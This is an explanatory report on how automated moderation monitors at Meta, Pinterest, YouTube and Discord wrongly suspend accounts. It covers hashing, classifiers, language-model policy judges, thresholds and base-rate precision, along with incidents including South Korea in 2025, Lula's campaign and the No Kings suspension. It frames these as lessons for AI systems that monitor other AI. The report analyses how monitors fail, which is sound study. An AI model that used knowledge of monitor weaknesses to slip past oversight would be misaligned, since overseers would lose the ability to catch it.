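# What mass wrongful account suspensions teach about relying on automated AI monitors

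## How platforms detect violations, suspend accounts and restore them

Content moderation means finding posts, messages and accounts that break an online service's rules, and acting on them. Software does most of this work on the largest services. A monitor is an automated system that watches behaviour and flags or acts on what it classifies as a violation. The heaviest penalty it can trigger is the loss of the account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls this disabling an account, YouTube calls it termination, and most users call it a ban. A suspension is wrongful when the account had not broken the rule in question.

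Moderation has always produced individual mistakes, but since 2025 Meta, Pinterest, YouTube and Discord have each reversed suspensions of accounts that had broken no rule, in some cases thousands at once. One bug at Discord, a chat service, may have led to around 8,200 erroneous bans, according to *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026). Such episodes can occur even when a platform's average accuracy is good. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta put its wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, but also disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. Understanding what happens when a usually accurate monitor is wrong about many cases at once starts with how the platforms' own systems work. The same question applies to AI systems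 that monitor other AI systems.

### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason platforms automate detection is volume. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and that automated detection accounted for 178.0 million of them. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million. Meta (2026) reported acting on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, up from 692 million in the previous quarter. Meta's *Detecting violations* lists over 15,000 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram together. If those reviewers had decided the fake-account cases by hand and done nothing else, each would have had roughly 800 a day, weekends included. YouTube terminated about 12 million channels in 2025, most of them for spam, scams and other deceptive content, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation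 concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*.

Platforms also use automation because it is fast. In the United States in the first half of 2025, Snap, which owns Snapchat, took a median of one minute from detecting sexual content to taking final action, and six minutes for child sexual exploitation. Automation also spares people from looking at some very unpleasant material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group generally critical of automated moderation, considers this automation's main benefit, but adds that the people who train the models have to look at similar material.

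Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new automated tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. These are the company's own figures, and they are averages. A monitor could outperform human reviewers on average and still make its mistakes in large batches.

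### A signal arrives

An account usually comes to a platform's attention in one of four ways: another user reports it, a classifier gives a high score to something it posted, a file it uploaded matches a known item, or the platform links it to a banned account.

Of the 3.07 million enforcement actions that Snap took in the United States in that half-year, 1.85 million began with reports and 1.22 million with the company's own detection. How much each route contributes depends on the offence. Reports led to 99% of the actions for harassment, while the company's own detection led to 81% of those for drugs. This is presumably because a drug advertisement is easy to recognise without context, whereas whether a message is insulting often depends on who is speaking to whom.

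A user's report does not guarantee human review. YouTube says it acts on user-flagged videos only after trained reviewers have examined them, but Meta automates the decision on whether to act when its technology can analyse the reported item.

Platforms also use an account's ties to other accounts as evidence, in addition to what it has posted. Meta's *Disabling accounts* lists liking or saving violating content, and belonging to groups removed under Meta's more severe policies, as possible grounds for disabling an account. YouTube uses both automation and people to find and terminate channels related to one it has already terminated, according to *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals*, from the marketing news site PPC Land.

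### Three ways to judge content

Similarity matching is the oldest and narrowest of the three methods. The platform keeps a database of fingerprints, or hashes, of known harmful files, computes a fingerprint for each new upload and looks for a near match. *MONET* (2026), a paper about removing duplicates from a large image collection, describes a common fingerprint called pHash. The software converts the image to grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which breaks the picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps the 64 coarsest components and records a 1 for each one above the median and a 0 for each one below. Two images count as near-duplicates if their 64-bit strings differ in only a few places.

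Because the fingerprint omits fine detail, an image can still match after it is resized or its colours change. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that major platforms use to find known images of child sexual abuse, also tolerates such changes, but *CaseLinker* (2026) notes that it cannot detect material that nobody has yet added to the list. Different images can also produce the same or nearly the same fingerprint. In *MONET*, pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background, fell into clusters whose fingerprints differed by a single bit. *MONET* used pHash to tidy a dataset, so this result does not give an error rate for PhotoDNA or for any platform's database, but it shows how an innocent picture can match a harmful one without looking like it.

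A trained classifier does not need a list, so it can catch an image that has never circulated before. Engineers train it on many examples that people have labelled as violating or not, and it learns statistical patterns that separate the two. It then uses those patterns to score each new item. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the company's AI learns from its review teams' past decisions. A classifier also learns the mistakes in the decisions it is trained on. It contains no written rule that anyone could consult, and when a policy changes, engineers generally have to gather new labels and train it again.

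The newest method gives a large language model the written policy each time it judges a piece of content. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model receives an instruction, the policy and the content, and estimates the probability that the content violates the policy. In the paper's example, the input also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a verdict, a probability and a passage of reasoning. A platform can change the rule by editing the policy text. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe this as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task, and their model is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

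OpenAI released models of the same type and stresses in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that developers can revise a policy repeatedly without retraining and can inspect the reasoning behind a verdict. But OpenAI also concedes in its technical report, as TechInformed noted, that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time required can rule out running the safeguard models on everything. In one hybrid approach, tested in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the model receives only the policy's labels, along with ten decided cases for each type of violation and ten harmless ones for contrast.

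Large platforms run these methods side by side. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026. A user who loses an account can seldom tell which method was used.

### Where to set the threshold

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case or acts on it. Lowering the threshold catches more violations, but the monitor also flags or acts on more innocent accounts.

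The figures below are invented for illustration. Of 100 accounts, 10 have broken a rule, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations, is 10%. The monitor gives each account a score between 0 and 1, and the platform suspends every account that scores above the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts suspended | 15 | 7 |
| Violators among them | 9 | 6 |
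| Innocent accounts among them (false positives) | 6 | 1 |
| Violators missed (false negatives) | 1 | 4 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 90, or 6.7% | 1 of 90, or 1.1% |
| Precision | 9 of 15, or 60% | 6 of 7, or 86% |

A false positive is an innocent case that the monitor flags, and a false negative is a real violation that it misses. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on how many innocent accounts are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of all innocent accounts, here 90, that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of enforcement actions, here suspensions, that are correct. At the lower threshold, the monitor flags fewer than 7% of innocent accounts, but two in five of its suspensions are wrong. Meta publishes precision for its enforcement in general, most recently about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, but not for account suspensions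 alone.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids flagging five innocent accounts but misses three more violators. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the violation and on what the platform does to flagged accounts.

Platforms can ease this trade-off by setting two thresholds, a lower one for sending a case to a human reviewer and a higher one for acting automatically. YouTube does roughly this. It generally sends machine flags to trained reviewers unless it has a high degree of certainty, as it does with much spam and with re-uploads of videos it has already judged. Similarly, under the Santa Clara Principles, standards that civil society groups drew up for platforms, companies should automate removals and suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes", as quoted by EFF.

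### Strikes and immediate removal

For most violations, penalties increase with repeated offences. YouTube gives a channel a warning for its first offence and a strike for the next. The first strike stops the owner from posting for a week and the second for two weeks. YouTube removes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a Facebook user gets a warning for the first strike and temporarily loses access to particular features for the second to sixth. From the seventh strike, the user cannot post for a set period, which is one day at first and 30 days from the tenth strike on. Facebook's strikes expire after a year.

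Platforms skip the usual escalating penalties for some violations. A Meta user can lose their account after posting child sexual exploitation material once or making one credible threat of serious violence. YouTube terminates a channel for a single case of severe abuse, or if the whole channel is dedicated to breaking a rule.

The fullest outside account of Meta's penalty system comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but found Meta's rules hard to follow and in places contradictory. For example, one Meta page lists a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another lists it only after ten. Instagram has few penalties between a warning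 and a permanent ban, because Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations and only stops them from broadcasting live.

On the strike track, a mistaken flag leads to a warning or a week-long block on posting, and the user has time to contest it before the next one. On the other track, which the Board calls "one and done", the user loses the account after a single mistaken flag. Monitors therefore have the least room for error on the most serious accusations. Many of the people who wrote to the Board said they had lost accounts over child exploitation content they had never posted.

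### Notice, appeal and what follows

After acting against an account, the platform notifies the user. YouTube emails the reason. Meta shows a message at the next login and indicates whether the user can request another review. But many of the more than 750 public comments the Oversight Board received described getting no explanation, no working appeal, or a refusal within moments. The comments do not show how often this happens, because people whose accounts are in good order do not write in.

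YouTube users have a year to appeal an account termination, with a written explanation, and the company reviews one appeal per termination. European Union law gives users the right to challenge such decisions. Platforms there have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, including decisions about posts as well as accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

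Accounts differ on who decides appeals at Meta. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) states that people make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. Constantin reported that, in the same month, Meta said it would give AI more power over appeals too. Both could be true if software handles the early rounds. The Oversight Board objected to handling appeals by rerunning the same automated process on the same inputs and expecting a different answer.

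The user gets the account back if the appeal succeeds and otherwise loses it permanently. Meta can then also delete the user's information.

### Why losing an account is worse than losing a post

When Meta notices that it removed a post by mistake, it restores the post and cancels the strike, so the user loses one item temporarily. A suspension takes away everything in the account, including content no one has ever questioned. On YouTube, losing a channel means losing all its videos. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, the owner also can earn no further revenue, may lose unpaid earnings, can no longer download the videos, and is barred from using or creating any other channel. Unlike someone who has lost only a post, a suspended user cannot reach followers on the platform to explain what happened.

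Some users depend on their accounts for income. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Constantin reported that Meta flagged the accounts for deletion in March 2026 over fraud and deception, then rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another. Roberts said that Meta's older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts that the Times raised with the company. Athenia Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when Meta deleted her accounts, which hackers had seized, over alleged child exploitation material. She sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

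## The suspension waves at Meta and Pinterest and what is known of their causes

Hanson's and Rodney's cases are public because a newspaper took them up. Outsiders learn of most wrongful suspensions in a similar way: users complain, reporters follow up a few of the complaints, and the company issues a short statement. Sometimes the company admits a mistake, and sometimes it quietly restores the account or denies that anything unusual is happening. It rarely explains what went wrong inside its systems, so many of the proposed causes are guesses, though some are good guesses.

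### Pinterest, April and May 2025

Pinterest users save images, called pins, to their own collections. In late April 2025 some users found that the company had deactivated their accounts. IBTimes UK's *Pinterest Mass Ban* put the number at thousands over about a fortnight, but did not say who had counted them. Pinterest was also deleting individual pins, and users reported that it had labelled pins of quilting magazines, cross-stitch and Minecraft bunk beds as adult content. One suspended user said they never posted and had saved only make-up, hair and fashion pictures. People who appealed got messages warning of delays because of the number of requests.

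Pinterest commented publicly on 1 May, after the news site Mashable asked for a statement. It said that it might deactivate accounts with content that broke its guidelines, and that anyone who suspected a mistake could message it. It did not admit to any mistakes until later in May, when it blamed "an internal error" that had "led to over-enforcement" in an apology quoted in TechIssuesToday's *pinterest admits mistake for mass account bans*. Social Media Today reported that Pinterest had reinstated most of the accounts by then, and that it had denied to TechCrunch that AI moderation was the cause. Pinterest instead pointed to an expanded effort to find and remove problematic content. It did not say how many accounts were involved or what the internal error was.

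That denial leaves open the possibility that an AI classifier was involved. Pinterest told 404 Media that it enforces its nudity rules with a combination of AI and human review (*Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation*). If an employee had set a threshold too low, a classifier could have flagged quilts while working as configured, and the company could truthfully call this an internal error and not a failure of AI. Social Media Today guessed at a similar cause, but Pinterest has not confirmed it. Users would have seen the same result if the classifier were bad at telling needlework from nudity.

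Complaints continued into early 2026. Tiana Oreglia, an artist who keeps reference pictures on Pinterest, told 404 Media that the site kept removing images of women, even when they were fully clothed, and that she could usually get the images back on appeal. Pinterest says people decide those appeals. Her complaint is about individual pins, not accounts, so it is weak evidence of a second wave of suspensions, but it suggests that the system still had trouble identifying adult content after the 2025 error.

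### South Korea, May and June 2025

Meta's 2025 suspension wave is best documented in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Mass Suspension of Instagram Accounts* traced it to at least the end of May, and some users reported a jump in suspensions on 3 and 4 June. Meta's notices cited its community guidelines, in some cases those on "account integrity", and gave users 180 days to request a review before the suspension became permanent. Some users lost linked Facebook and Threads accounts at the same time.

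One of the suspended users was a journalist. *Thousands of Koreans were banned from Instagram this week* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) describes how the reporter appealed, sent a photo of their face as instructed, and was then also asked for an identity card. The reporter looked for help in a chat group for suspended users, but it already had 3,000 members, the most the app allows. A second group had 2,800. These figures give a rough sense of scale at best, because the first group was full, some people may have joined both, and nobody checked whether the members had broken a rule.

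Meta's explanation changed over the following weeks. The Asia Business Daily's *My Post Is Pornography?* cited a post by Choi Min-hee, the lawmaker who chaired the parliamentary committee responsible for communications, saying that Meta was restoring accounts in stages as of 10 June. The next day a Meta Korea spokesperson told the JoongAng Daily that both AI and people screened accounts, but could not confirm that AI had caused the suspensions. *Meta admits possible AI overreach in South Korean account bans* (Lee, 2025) reported that by 18 June Meta had admitted its AI moderation tools may have enforced its rules too aggressively. In mid-July *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans* (Moon, 2025) reported that Meta Korea had acknowledged a technical error, that many users were still locked out, and that some of them were accused of sexually exploiting minors. One student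 had lost an account after uploading an illustration for a class project.

The admission about AI is the most specific of these, but the public learned of it second-hand, from Choi's account of a meeting with the company. "Technical error" could mean a faulty model, a wrongly configured rule or a software bug.

South Korea's communications regulator has since inspected Meta and seen some of the company's own material. It announced a formal investigation on 11 February 2026, Digital Today reported. According to the same report, an official presumed that the suspensions were a side effect of changes Meta made to Instagram's algorithm after a US congressional hearing on child safety in January 2024. This fits an earlier post by Choi, quoted in a Malaysiakini column, which said Meta was conducting a global crackdown on child and youth pornography. The regulator is better placed to judge the cause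 than most outsiders, but "presumed" was the official's own word, and the investigation was only starting.

### Accusations of child sexual exploitation

Outside South Korea, the reports that drew the most attention concerned people whom Meta had accused of child sexual exploitation. In July 2025, BBC News reported on three of them under changed names. David, from Aberdeen, lost his Instagram account on 4 June. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled it along with his Facebook account. Faisal, a student in London who was starting to earn money from art commissions, lost his Instagram account on 6 June. He appealed, and Meta banned him permanently a few minutes later. The BBC raised both cases with Meta on 3 July. Meta restored David's account within hours and Faisal's after about five hours. A third man, Salim, also took his case to journalists and got his accounts back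 almost a week after the ban.

Meta declined to comment on the three cases and told the BBC it was not aware of a spike in erroneous suspensions. David and Faisal each received the same email, in which the company apologised for having "got this wrong". The apologies are compatible with Meta's statement to the BBC, because a company that makes a steady number of mistakes every week can apologise for each one without seeing a spike.

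Meta admitted a wider problem with Facebook Groups, the communities that users set up around a shared interest. According to Engage Web, a marketing blog, Meta acknowledged that its bots had wrongly flagged some groups and began restoring them, including one with more than 680,000 members that it had removed over supposed links to harmful organisations. A moderator of a group about AI with 3.5 million members temporarily lost the group and his personal page, and Meta then told him the system had made a mistake. Meta denied that the problem extended beyond groups.

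Meta reported fewer enforcement mistakes during the months of the complaints. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had cut weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since starting a campaign against over-enforcement that January. This does not refute the complaints, because the figure excludes South Korea and Britain and covers enforcement in general. Removed posts could easily outnumber disabled accounts by enough that wrongful suspensions rose while total mistakes fell.

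Accusations also came before and after June 2025. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that Meta had disabled his business account on 26 April over child exploitation, and that he was still waiting for an answer to his appeal about 130 days later. Jesse Vetterl, a paramedic, lost his account over a similar accusation at the end of August. In Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*, Linda O'Connor described losing her Facebook account in late 2025, and Rachel Froio, a restaurant owner, lost her Instagram account in January 2026. Neither knew the cause, but O'Connor suspected a photo of her with her great-grandchild, and Froio suspected a video about her young employees with the words "love these kids".

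Press attention did not get every account restored. Froio recovered hers within days by following Meta's ordinary instructions. O'Connor got a phone call from Meta after the station made enquiries, but was still waiting for access days later. Cheryl Gilson, who runs a printing business and had been locked out since 2024 after what she suspected was a hacking attempt, heard nothing. Constantin described an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, then restored again. In July 2026 Michael McConnell of the Oversight Board called Meta's account disabling "unexplained" and criticised its appeal mechanisms, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026).

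By then Meta had made another mass error, with a much clearer cause. From late on 14 June 2026, a technical fault in Meta's age verification led to wrongful suspensions of Facebook, Instagram and Threads users around the world, Pan reported from Taiwan in *Social Media Platform Account Suspensions* (2026). Meta promised to find and restore the affected accounts itself, and by the afternoon of 17 June it had restored nearly 90% of them, according to figures that Taiwan's digital ministry collected. David and Faisal had waited a month and then needed a broadcaster to intervene. A company may be able to list the accounts hit by a single known fault, but it has no such list when its monitor has wrongly flagged thousands of people for different reasons.

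### The restrictions on Lula's campaign

In the autumn of 2026 Meta's errors affected two election campaigns. Meta disabled the advertising account of Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's re-election campaign on Wednesday 23 September (Ribeiro, 2026, *President Lula campaign says Meta blocked its ad account*), less than two weeks before the first round of voting. *Meta Blocks President Lula’s Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* (Cunha, 2026) reported that Lula's Facebook page went down too, but other outlets mentioned only the ads. The campaign appealed and asked Meta to restore the account within six hours (Luiz, 2026, *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno*). The account was working again the same day, but Meta had still given no reason by the time of a 25 September report (Pordeus León, 2026, *Meta desabilitou anúncios do perfil de Lula no Facebook*).

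On 10 October Lula's campaign went to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court and accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Beyond the ad account, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also alleged that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. The court gave Meta 48 hours to respond. The judge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, observed that the events had taken place in an environment that only Meta controls, according to Richter (2026), in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais, about $98,000, a day.

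Meta responded the next day with a different explanation for each complaint. According to ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026), Meta attributed the problems to unrelated global faults, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations. One fault had frozen view counts on Instagram's short videos in more than 100 countries, and another had disrupted the creation of some ads for a day. Meta also said that a loophole had briefly stopped some users from generating AI images of Lula, while they could still generate images of Bolsonaro for another day. According to Morales's *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (2026), Meta said that about 70% of the measures against Lula's accounts had followed court orders. The company also admitted a one-hour shutdown of ads.

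Some of these explanations are more convincing than others. A view counter that froze in more than 100 countries is unlikely to have been aimed at one Brazilian candidate. But the image generator did treat the two men differently, if only briefly, and Meta did not address why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's channels, which the court had ruled illegal. In leaked messages reported by the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts faced restrictions, but engineers insisted that the cause was technical.

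Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that the errors had varied by candidate, which in their view undermined Meta's technical explanation, and that Meta had not fully complied with the court's orders. But Bolsonaro's campaign also joined the case and complained of unfair treatment. Meta listed 17 measures it was taking, including human review of automatic restrictions on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for failing to comply with its orders, according to *Meta é multada em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões do TSE* (2026) from Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet. The fine does not establish what caused the restrictions.

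### The No Kings account

No Kings is a coalition that organises protests against US President Donald Trump. On 17 October 2026 it held nearly 3,000 events, by its own count, to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, when the events were at their height, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The page was gone for about 90 minutes, and the organisers could not use it again until 5:33 p.m.

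Shortly after 6 p.m., Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, apologised. He said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings in the lead-up to the protests. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

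The next day Stone gave another explanation, saying engineers had traced the suspension to reading activity rather than posting. A tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate. Meta's security system flagged this as bot traffic. About an hour later, an automated review found that the account should not have been suspended. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) noted that Stone did not say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or what it was doing.

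Business Standard, which carried a Bloomberg report, treated the second statement as a clarification of the first. Legum treated it as a different explanation, which seems more accurate because posting and reading are different activities. The new explanation was also harder to check. The coalition had rebutted the first by pointing to how often No Kings had posted, which anyone could see, but records of what an account has read are not public. If the second explanation is true, the monitor correctly detected that software was operating the account, and the mistake was to treat this as grounds for suspension.

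Ten days later Meta suspended another political account. Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, was holding a rally on 27 October when her campaign's Instagram page for Latino voters disappeared. It was back by early the next morning, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). The notice cited "account integrity", the same phrase South Korean users had seen 16 months earlier, and gave her the same 180 days to appeal. Wallace reported that Meta blamed an error in its systems.

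Legum listed the No Kings suspension among several errors that had affected Trump's critics. Besides Lula, he cited Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Instagram suspended the groups' accounts in September, which Meta said was a mistake. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. But a list of mistakes against one side cannot show bias on its own, because it leaves out any mistakes against the other. A fair test would use Meta's data to compare error rates for similar accounts across the political spectrum.

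### How to tell a wave from a steady error rate

The evidence for the 2025 wave also lacks a denominator. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 27,000 had signed a petition by July 2025. Boston 25 News found more than 300 complaints against Meta in a Massachusetts database for 2025, though some may not have concerned lost accounts. Without knowing how many accounts Meta suspended in the same period, and how many of those suspensions were correct, nobody can calculate an error rate or tell whether it rose.

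Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that Facebook, Instagram and Threads had sent over 2 million reports of child sexual exploitation in three months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. More than 486,000 of them involved inappropriate interactions with children. Some people whom Meta suspended over this material had certainly shared it, and they have good reason to deny it. Hacked accounts also make wrongful suspensions harder to count, because when an intruder posts illegal images, the monitor may correctly flag the account even though its owner didn't post them, as perhaps happened to Rodney.

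Publicity can also make a constant error rate look like a surge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 people every week and one in 100 complains in public, which makes ten complaints a week. Then a news story appears, other suspended users realise that they are not alone, and one in ten complains. Public complaints rise to 100 a week, although the number of wrongful suspensions has not changed.

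Petitions are particularly hard to interpret because signatures accumulate and people can sign without having lost an account. The total was nearly 56,000 at the end of January 2026 and more than 60,000 that July, if these figures are from the same petition. The rate of signing had slowed sharply, which could mean that Meta was making fewer mistakes or only that the petition had dropped out of the news.

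Reversals are better evidence of individual mistakes. Meta restored three accounts that the BBC had picked out from over 100, which suggests that its appeals process had failed to correct mistakes that someone at the company could recognise within hours. Reporters presumably pursue the most convincing cases, though, so these reversals don't suggest that Meta would restore the rest.

The timing of complaints and the companies' responses help distinguish a real wave of wrongful suspensions from the usual background of complaints. In South Korea, complaints rose over a few days, Meta restored accounts in stages, and it eventually acknowledged a technical error, so a real surge there is hard to doubt. The same is true of Pinterest and of the age verification fault. The evidence for a worldwide surge in false accusations of child exploitation is weaker. The BBC's cases date from the same week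 as the jump in South Korea, but similar cases occurred from April 2025 to January 2026. There may have been a surge in June on top of a steady error rate, or the rate may have been high throughout. Meta could probably determine which, since it noticed the late-2025 bug that inflated its false positives and so evidently tracks them.

Claims that AI caused a given wave need even more care. CTV News reported that the suspensions appeared to be linked to Meta's AI monitoring, and quoted a computer scientist, Richard Zhao, who blamed mistakes by AI. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at Northumbria University, told the BBC that the root of the problem was hard to know, and suggested recent changes to the wording of Meta's guidelines as a possible cause. Neither had access to Meta's systems. Others can then repeat such guesses as fact. The OECD runs a database of AI incidents with machine-written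 summaries. The summary in its entry *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* attributes the bans to Instagram's "AI-powered moderation system" without qualification, but the same entry later describes the moderation as only "likely involving AI".

### The incidents compared

The table separates what each company admitted from what remains in dispute. It also includes YouTube's November 2025 channel terminations and Discord's 2026 bug.

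| Incident | Scale | Cause the company admitted | Cause in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, April–May 2025 | Thousands, according to IBTimes UK; no company figure | An internal error that led to over-enforcement | Users blamed AI moderation; Pinterest denied it |
| Facebook and Instagram in South Korea, May–June 2025 | Thousands, according to Lee | A technical error; possible AI over-enforcement, according to a lawmaker | A regulator's official presumed an algorithm change |
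| Facebook Groups, June 2025 | Unknown; one group had over 680,000 members | Bots wrongly flagged groups | Whether the problem extended to personal accounts |
| Child exploitation accusations at Meta, 2025–2026 | Over 100 people contacted BBC News; true number unknown | Mistakes in individual cases only | Whether there was a surge, and whether AI caused it |
| YouTube, November 2025 | No exact figure | Mistakes in individual cases | The role of automation |
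| Meta's enforcement, late 2025 | False positives briefly more than doubled | A bug | None reported |
| Discord, 2026 | Around 8,200 bans | A bug in its safety systems | None reported |
| Meta's age verification, June 2026 | Users worldwide; total unknown | A technical fault | None reported |
| Albanian protest groups, September 2026 | Several accounts | An unspecified mistake | Political bias, as Legum suggested |
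| Lula's campaign, September–October 2026 | One ad account, plus restrictions on posts | Several unrelated technical faults | Political bias, which Meta denied |
| No Kings, 17 October 2026 | One account | First frequent posting, then rapid reading by a Claude tool | No Kings rejected the first explanation |
| Angie Nixon's campaign, 27 October 2026 | One account | An error in Meta's systems | None established |

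## Why a small error rate still produces many wrongful suspensions

Malfunctions explain several of the incidents in the table, but a monitor that works as intended also suspends innocent people. On a platform with billions of users, wrongly flagging even one innocent account in a thousand can lead to millions of wrongful suspensions.

### Precision depends on the base rate

In an invented example, a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 1 in 10,000 breaks a particular rule, so there are 100 violators and 999,900 innocent accounts. The monitor catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent accounts. Most people would call this a good monitor, but it flags 95 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 95 out of 1,095, or just under 9%. If the platform suspends every flagged account, more than nine in ten suspensions are wrongful.

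The same calculation works for any monitor. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of violators that the monitor catches) and f the false-positive rate. Guilty accounts that the monitor flags make up b × d of all accounts, and innocent accounts that it flags make up (1 − b) × f. This gives the formula for precision, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) also uses:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

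The table below applies the same monitor to a million accounts and changes only how common violations are.

| Base rate | Violators caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

When violations are rarer, a monitor flags almost as many innocent accounts but has far fewer violators to catch, so a larger share of the accounts it flags are innocent. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel on it.

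Common test scores for detectors can hide the problem. ROC AUC, a standard score for how well a detector separates two groups, does not depend on the base rate, which here is the share of interactions that are attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a fraud defence that stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. If 1% of interactions are attacks, it also interrupts 990 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of interrupted interactions that are attacks, is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, its false alarm rate has to fall to a tenth to keep precision at about that level.

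A low base rate can also change which detector is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble, which combines several detectors. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the images flagged by the single detector would be AI-generated, compared with 13% for the ensemble, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

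In the million-account example, a better detection rate would barely improve precision. A monitor that caught all 100 violators and still flagged 1,000 innocent accounts would have a precision of 9.1%. To reach 90%, it could flag only about 10 innocent accounts, or one in 100,000.

The platform could instead raise the base rate by checking only accounts that users report. Suppose users report 10,000 of the million accounts, including 80 of the 100 violators. With the same error rates, the monitor catches 76 violators and wrongly flags about 10 innocent accounts. Its precision is then 88%, but it misses 24 violators instead of 5. The real result would probably be worse, because innocent accounts that get reported tend to look more like violators than other innocent accounts do.

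### How Meta measures its precision

Platforms seldom know their base rates well enough to use the formula, so Meta estimates precision by sampling. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people review a sample of the content the company has acted against and label each item as violating or not violating. The share they label as violating is the estimate, which comes with a 95% confidence range. Labellers make mistakes, so two people may check the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

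Labelling is harder without context. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled but annotators had judged safe. Some were replies that the annotators had read without the rest of the conversation, so it is unclear whether Bluesky or the annotators were wrong.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large-scale spam attacks. Meta later began publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, it reported about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from nearly 13% to about 8%,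 while Facebook's share hardly changed.

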